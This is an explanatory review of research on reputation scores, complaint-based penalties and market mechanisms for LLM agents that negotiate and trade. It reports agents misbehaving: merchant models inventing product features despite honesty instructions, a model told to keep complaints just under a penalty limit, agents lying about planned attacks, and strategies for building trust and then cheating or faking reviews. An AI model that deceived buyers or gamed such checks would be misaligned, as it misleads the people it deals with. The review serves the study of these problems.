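None of the differences between no scores and scores alone is statistically reliable with any of the three methods. The largest gain was 23 points, for Grok with instructions. Gemini's largest gain was 16 points, when it used its own criteria.

To test whether instructions helped simply by encouraging agents to compromise, Sarker and colleagues also gave instructed agents meaningless scores. With one hard bargainer, instructed Grok agents reached agreement in 49.0% of games when every score was 0.5, 55.5% when the scores were random, and 68.5% when the scores were real. In another test, instructed Grok agents received the beta scores that uninstructed agents had formed. Agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so the uninstructed agents already had nearly all the information they needed.

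Their mistake was in how they voted. If the saboteur rejects an honest party's proposal, the deal passes only if all three other honest parties accept. If they vote independently and each accepts an adequate deal half the time, it passes one time in eight. If each accepts 70% of the time, it passes about one time in three. Hard bargainers often rejected the deal to hold out for a better offer, which helped the saboteur block it. They usually knew who the saboteur was, but they recognized in only 0.8% of these cases that its rejection made their own vote decisive.

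With instructions, Grok's hard bargainers rejected fewer adequate deals, and proposers using either model designed more deals to pass without the saboteur's vote. Gemini's hard bargainers mostly ignored their trust scores or set them aside when casting the deciding vote, which may be why Gemini's scores brought smaller gains despite being more accurate.

The scores protected the other parties from the saboteur but gave it no reason to behave better, because being trusted helps it only to block agreements. A party that wanted good deals in later games would have more to lose from a bad reputation. The results also provide little evidence about models that negotiate well without help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, both with reasoning, already reached agreement in about 95% of games without scores.

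### A record of who told the truth

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents can see how truthful their neighbors have been. Twenty agents running GPT-5-mini build industry and armies on a network where each has about five neighbors. They can attack a neighbor to take its industry. Industry and armies use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The instructions falsely tell the agents that they can regenerate the biosphere.

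Before each turn, agents may announce whom they plan to attack, if anyone. An announcement is false if the agent then does something else. In some runs, each agent also saw a summary of how often its neighbors' announcements had matched their actions. This record was associated with better outcomes, whether or not the instructions said that agents were allowed to lie:

| | Biosphere left | Agents surviving |
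|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie, no record | 40% | 26% |
| No permission to lie, record | 54% | 32% |
| Permission to lie, no record | 46% | 40% |
| Permission to lie, record | 61% | 47% |

With the record, the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13% to zero. The percentages fit 30 runs under each condition, which would mean the biosphere ran out in four runs without the record and in none with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine even if the record had no effect, so this part of the result needs more runs.

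The record barely changed the number of attacks. An agent that announces an attack and then carries it out keeps a perfect record of truthfulness, so this kind of reputation gives it no reason to stop attacking. In Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, the Llama agents cooperated but received low trust scores because their announcements were false. A general measure of truthfulness can therefore reward harmful conduct and penalize helpful conduct, so designers who want agents to keep their agreements need to record whether they do.

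### False reports

The environment writes the records in CoopEval and the sustainability game, so agents can't falsify them. Sarker and colleagues' agents rely on their own assessments, so a counterpart can mislead them during a negotiation but can't give them a false report about another agent. Agents can influence one another's assessments in RepuNet and in the original beta system, which combines feedback from many agents.

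Under the beta rule, false reports do the most damage to newcomers. Suppose four agents each report one good game with Red, and the program adds up their reports without discounting older ones. Red's score is 5/6, or 0.83. If one of the four lies and reports a bad game, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. If Red is new and the liar is the only one to report, the score is 0.33 instead of the 0.67 an honest report would give. Newcomers are already distrusted because agents can easily take new names. This also makes lying easier, since one operator can file reports under several names.

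Private records prevent this, but other agents get no warning. In a group of 20, an agent could cheat each of the other 19 once before they all knew that it cheats. With an accurate shared record, it could cheat only one before the rest were warned.

RepuNet's design limits the effect of false praise more than that of false blame. Gossip alone can't create a link between two agents that have never met, so an accomplice's praise doesn't directly win an offender new partners. But gossip can persuade an agent to cut an existing link, so a malicious agent could spread false blame to make a rival lose partners.

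### Conduct that is hard to judge

A tough but honest negotiator and a saboteur may both reject nine offers out of ten, so Sarker and colleagues tell agents using the beta rule not to treat firmness, rejections or unmet demands alone as negative evidence. A negative observation requires something more specific, such as breaking a commitment, or demanding an option and then rejecting it without explanation once another party offers it. Polite language does not count as positive evidence.

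This caution protects the saboteur as well as hard bargainers. Under the beta rule, honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 that every agent starts with. The agents could identify the saboteur only because they had praised the others. An honest newcomer to the group would have a score much like a saboteur's.

The fixed list of measures, which does count rejections, led to the opposite error of distrusting honest parties. When Gemini used the list, 70% to 73% of the votes on distrusted parties' proposals were on proposals from parties that were in fact honest, mostly hard bargainers. An agent that expects to be distrusted for bargaining hard might accept bad deals to protect its reputation.

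### Building a good record in order to spend it

An agent can behave well until it has a high reputation score and then use that trust to cheat. Sarker and colleagues' saboteur has the same aim in all 20 games, so their detection rates do not measure how quickly agents would catch a saboteur that cooperated for the first ten games.

The beta rule reacts slowly to such a change. After a very long clean record, the score is about 0.92. If every later game is entirely bad, it falls to 0.83, 0.76, 0.69, 0.63, 0.58, 0.53 and 0.48. Partners who deal with anyone scoring at least 0.5 would let the agent cheat seven times in a row. The agent could also cheat in almost half of its games indefinitely, because a steady, even mix of good and bad games leads to a score of about 0.5.

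A higher cutoff reduces the damage. At 0.8, the agent can cheat only twice before partners turn it away, and it must behave well in at least 86% of its games to stay above the cutoff. But a newcomer then needs four games without cheating to qualify, so some agents must deal with it while its score is still too low. Forgetting old reports faster would also expose the agent's change in behavior sooner, but a single false or mistaken report would then do more harm.

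A program that gives every game equal weight also lets an agent build a high score on small deals and then cheat on a large one, much as the Learned Deviator in Diplomacy kept its contracts until it could gain by breaking one. If an agent's clean record is worth 30 in future business, it will cheat when doing so gains 50, however high its score. Weighting each game by its value would make a record of small deals count for less, but partners would still need to entrust an agent with no more than its reputation is worth to it.

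## Penalties in a marketplace that cannot check the truth

Most of the sanctions described so far rely on a program that detects every breach, which a marketplace for ordinary goods doesn't have. If an AI agent advertises a leaky jacket as waterproof, the platform usually finds out only when a buyer complains, and some buyers complain about jackets that match their descriptions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated such a marketplace and designed a penalty that depends only on complaints. Their study is a preprint, and they leave testing in a live marketplace to future work.

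A false listing induces a sale by misstating a fact. It differs from a broken promise because the merchant says nothing about what it will do later. If anyone detects the lie, it is the buyers, and the platform then punishes the merchant. This enforcement also hurts honest merchants, who lose sales when buyers complain by mistake.

### Merchants that invent features

The simulation uses real catalogs covering 3,350 brands. Each merchant is a language model that receives its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, then writes a listing. An added attribute counts as fabricated if it appears nowhere in the product's full record, so a merchant that correctly guesses an attribute it wasn't shown is not counted as fabricating.

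Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the attributes that models added were false, even though the models were told to advertise only genuine ones. Yang and colleagues describe this as fabricating in a majority of listings, but the rate is a share of added attributes, not of listings. The models' instructions also conflicted. In one version of the pressure, they were told that their only objective was to beat competitors, and in the other, to ignore generic disclaimers.

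Only one of six wordings of the honesty instruction made a large difference, and only for two models. It warned that lies would lead to complaints and a penalty. With this warning, fabrication under pressure to win fell to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 81% for Gemma-3-27B and 72% for Llama-3.3-70B.

The lies also misled buyers. When language models acting as shoppers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, Gemma picked the false one 80% of the time and the other three models at least 95%.

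### From complaints to a penalty

Let H be the share of buyers a merchant misleads, q the chance that a misled buyer complains, and e the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. The platform sees only the complaint rate:

**D = q × H + e × (1 − H) + random noise**

Yang and colleagues assume that q falls as the merchant's reputation r rises, because buyers scrutinize a trusted seller less. The value of r runs from 0 to 1, and the merchant sees it as a rating of up to five stars. After each round, r recovers by a fraction ρ of its distance to 1 and falls by the penalty P.

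The simplest penalty is flat, P = c × D, where c sets its strength. Yang and colleagues propose a different one, which they call CARP:

**P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)**

The platform ignores complaints up to a tolerated rate τ, and λ makes the penalty harsher for merchants with better reputations. In the simulation, λ is about 3.6 and τ is about 0.075.

Suppose that 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and that a dishonest merchant misleads half its buyers. A misled buyer complains 54% of the time about a one-star merchant (r = 0.2), but only 20% of the time about a five-star merchant (r = 1). These rates are invented, but the ratio between them is close to what a λ of 3.6 assumes. With c = 0.5, the penalties are:

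| Merchant | Reputation | Complaint rate | Flat penalty | CARP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2 | 5% | 0.025 | 0 |
| Honest | 1 | 5% | 0.025 | 0 |
| Dishonest | 0.2 | 29.5% | 0.148 | 0.189 |
| Dishonest | 1 | 12.5% | 0.063 | 0.115 |

For the dishonest five-star merchant, for example, the CARP penalty is 0.5 × 4.6 × (0.125 − 0.075) = 0.115.

The flat penalty takes 0.025 from an honest merchant's reputation in every round. If ρ is 0.1, the merchant's reputation settles at 0.75, where recovery balances this loss. The flat penalty takes less than half as much from the trusted liar as from the distrusted one, although both mislead the same share of buyers. To take 0.115 from the trusted liar, the platform would have to raise c to 0.92, which would lower the honest merchant's reputation to 0.54.

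CARP avoids that trade-off, but in this example it still punishes a dishonest merchant less if it is trusted. The tolerance subtracts 7.5 points from both merchants' complaint rates, which is a larger share of the trusted merchant's rate. The five-star merchant can mislead one buyer in six before it is penalized, compared with about one in 20 for the one-star merchant.

Random noise could also hurt small honest merchants. A merchant with 20 sales in a round exceeds the tolerance with just two complaints, which happens in about 26% of rounds at a 5% rate of mistaken complaints. A merchant with 1,000 sales would almost never exceed it at that rate.

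### How well it worked, and what the platform must assume

Yang and colleagues compared CARP with five other penalty rules, using merchants that also received a reminder described below. Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 89% under CARP without the tolerance. They kept 96% under each of the other three rules, which were the beta reputation system that Sarker and colleagues adapted for negotiators and two rules that monitor complaints over time. With all four models, CARP also had the best overall score, which counts both misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales. But the test favored CARP, because the simulator generates complaints by the formula that CARP was designed for.

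A real platform would have to supply several things that it can't observe directly:

- The rate of mistaken complaints. Yang and colleagues estimate it from the merchants with the fewest complaints, which works as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group.
- How much less often misled buyers complain about trusted merchants. Complaints alone can't reveal this, because the platform never learns which buyers were misled.
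- The margin of tolerance above the rate of mistaken complaints, and the overall strength of the penalty.

The first assumption is hard to reconcile with the high fabrication rates that motivated the study. If nearly all merchants lie, even those with the fewest complaints may be liars, in which case the platform will set its tolerance too high. If it mistakes a complaint rate of 15% for the honest rate and adds the same 50% margin as before, the tolerance becomes 22.5% and the five-star liar in the example escapes punishment. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the honest rate from an even smaller group of merchants when liars are common, but that helps only if some merchants are honest.

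They also tested merchants that try to exploit the tolerance. A model told to keep complaints against it just below the limit misjudged the limit, fabricated 47% to 77% of its added claims, and lost its reputation. A perfectly calculating liar would do better, but would cause harm of only 0.023 on a scale where 1 means that every buyer is misled. The harm rises to 0.088 if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 0.125 if 20% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The penalty stops working when misled buyers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones.

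### The penalty needed a reminder

A penalty can protect buyers by driving away a merchant's customers, even if the merchant becomes no more honest. To find out whether merchants also changed their listings, Yang and colleagues added a short note called SPARC, which a merchant receives only after its reputation falls. The note says that the merchant's last change is hurting it and tells the merchant to reverse that change. A version with memory repeats the lesson for the rest of the run.

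They compared four conditions. In two of them, lying was free because the merchant's reputation stayed high whatever it did. Two conditions used a placebo, a note of similar length about the wording and organization of listings, which merchants received in the same rounds as the SPARC note. With the memory version, the results were:

| Does lying hurt reputation? | Note | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
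| No | None | Comparison group |
| No | Placebo | Between 4 points higher and 2 points lower |
| Yes | Placebo | About the same as with the placebo and free lying |
| Yes | SPARC | 17 to 62 points lower than with the placebo and free lying |

The drop was 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones, give or take 3 or 4 points each. Yang and colleagues don't label the four figures, but their usual order would make them Gemma, Llama, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini. With the note, Gemma still fabricated 16% of its added claims and Llama 20%. Without memory, merchants went back to lying once their reputations recovered.

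The penalty by itself had almost no effect on what the merchants wrote. In terms of the keep-or-break condition, it made lying less profitable, but the models did not work out which of their actions had lost them sales. Even when the prompt explained in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints and lost sales, fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% with SPARC.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest rather than obedience. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the SPARC note is itself an instruction. No condition gave merchants the same note without a real loss, so they may have just been following the instruction. The placebo with memory also included an instruction to keep applying whatever approach had been working, which may have discouraged merchants from changing anything.

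The merchants' explanations have the same problem. With SPARC, in 62% to 80% of explanations the merchant blamed a fall in reputation or sales on a claim it had added, but it had just read in the note that its last change was to blame.

A platform can impose CARP, but it can't install SPARC without the agreement of the merchant's operator, who writes the merchant's prompt. The note's instructions can also mislead an honest merchant into removing a true attribute if mistaken complaints lower the merchant's reputation after it adds that attribute.

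### Eight ways to run a market

A platform can also try to prevent cheating instead of punishing it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares the two approaches in a barter market of 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produces one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return. The program records every such defection, so detection is perfect.

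The market ran for 200 rounds under each set of rules. There were no saboteurs in the first 50 rounds. Ng and Shen then added programs that always defect, until they made up 16 of the 34 agents in the last 50 rounds. The table shows the average payoff per honest agent:

| Mechanism | How it works | First 50 rounds | Last 50 | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both traders delegate the exchange to a neutral program, neither can cheat | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
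| Network rewiring | Agents see reputation scores and can cut links to cheats | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A regulator program warns repeat offenders, then fines them 2, 4 or 6, then suspends them | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can send messages, as they can under every other rule | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Traders can sign contracts that make an offender pay the victim 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
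| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Judicial | A victim pays 1 to complain and receives 3 if it wins, while the offender pays 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Any agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation, which punishes no one, did best. It makes an accepted trade binding if both sides want that. Agents used it for 57.8% of their trades.

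Voluntary punishment came last. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free riding, in which agents leave the punishing to others. But if nobody had spent points on sanctions, the market should have done about as well as with communication alone, and it was far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteur arrived. Each point spent on a sanction destroys 4 in total, so spending about 0.65 points per agent per round would account for the gap of about 2.6. Either honest agents were punishing one another or the option to punish made them trade less.

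Free riding can't explain the weak result for complaints either, because a victim with a valid case gains 2 by filing one. Ng and Shen think the fee and the fine for false complaints deterred agents from using the system.

Contracts were the second most effective mechanism in Tewolde and colleagues' simpler games, but in this marketplace they reduced trade from 12,563 exchanges under communication alone to 2,717. Agents rejected many contracts or let them expire, and broke 21.3% of those that fell due. An agent that failed to deliver a unit saved only the production cost of 1, so paying 6 to break a contract was rarely worthwhile. Some of the breaches presumably came from the saboteurs, or from agents that had promised goods they did not have.

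Each result comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the differences. When Ng and Shen tried to break mediation with saboteurs controlled by a language model, the first version raised honest agents' payoffs by 14%. The most damaging version, which cited real trades but added claims about traders' motives that nobody could check, lowered them by 13.3%. Both changes are larger than the gap of about 7% between governance and communication alone. The saboteurs in the main comparison defect even when doing so hurts them, so the results show how well each mechanism protects honest agents but provide little evidence about whether it deters agents that respond to incentives.

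### Agents that trade with real money

No published field study appears to have measured whether penalties or reputation make AI agents more honest in real trade with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. But the owners were colleagues who later exchanged the goods in person, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive and described no penalties.

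Public records of agents' reputations do exist. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries on public blockchains where agents can create an identity and receive feedback. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined more than 150,000 feedback records from three blockchains:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
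| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This method may flag some innocent reviewers, since companies that manage accounts for many customers also fund them from one place. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether manipulated scores led anyone to lose money.

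Payments are harder to fake than reviews only if the money changes hands. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on the Base blockchain over 280 days. Of these payments, 21.2% were fictitious, such as accounts paying themselves, and another 63.8% stayed within groups of linked accounts. They could trace only $187,861 to services they could name.

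*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rating that makes such payments less useful to a cheat. The rating recommends a new seller to a buyer only if other customers of the buyer's existing suppliers have paid that seller. A cheat can create fake customers, but their payments count only after they have spent real money with those suppliers. In tests with simulated attackers, manipulating the rating cost about 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard recommendation method. However, a payment shows only that somebody bought something, so a customer who paid once and was cheated still counts in the seller's favor.

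A seller can also abandon a bad record and start again. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) analyze this choice mathematically in *Tempting the Agent*. A better reputation brings in more business, which increases both what the seller would lose by cheating and what it could steal. If the seller could steal more than its reputation is worth, a deposit that it forfeits for cheating can cover the gap. For example, if a clean record is worth 30 and cheating would gain 50, a deposit of 20 removes the profit, as long as cheating is always detected. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest business more expensive, which can reduce the effort a seller puts into its work.

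Someone still has to decide whether the seller cheated. Some agent markets hold the buyer's payment until a third agent, called an evaluator, has checked the work. *SoK (2026)*, a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that a seller could bribe the evaluator or secretly operate it. Checking can also cost more than the purchase. Ramji and colleagues give $1 as an example of an evaluator's minimum charge, while the median payment in their data is $0.01.
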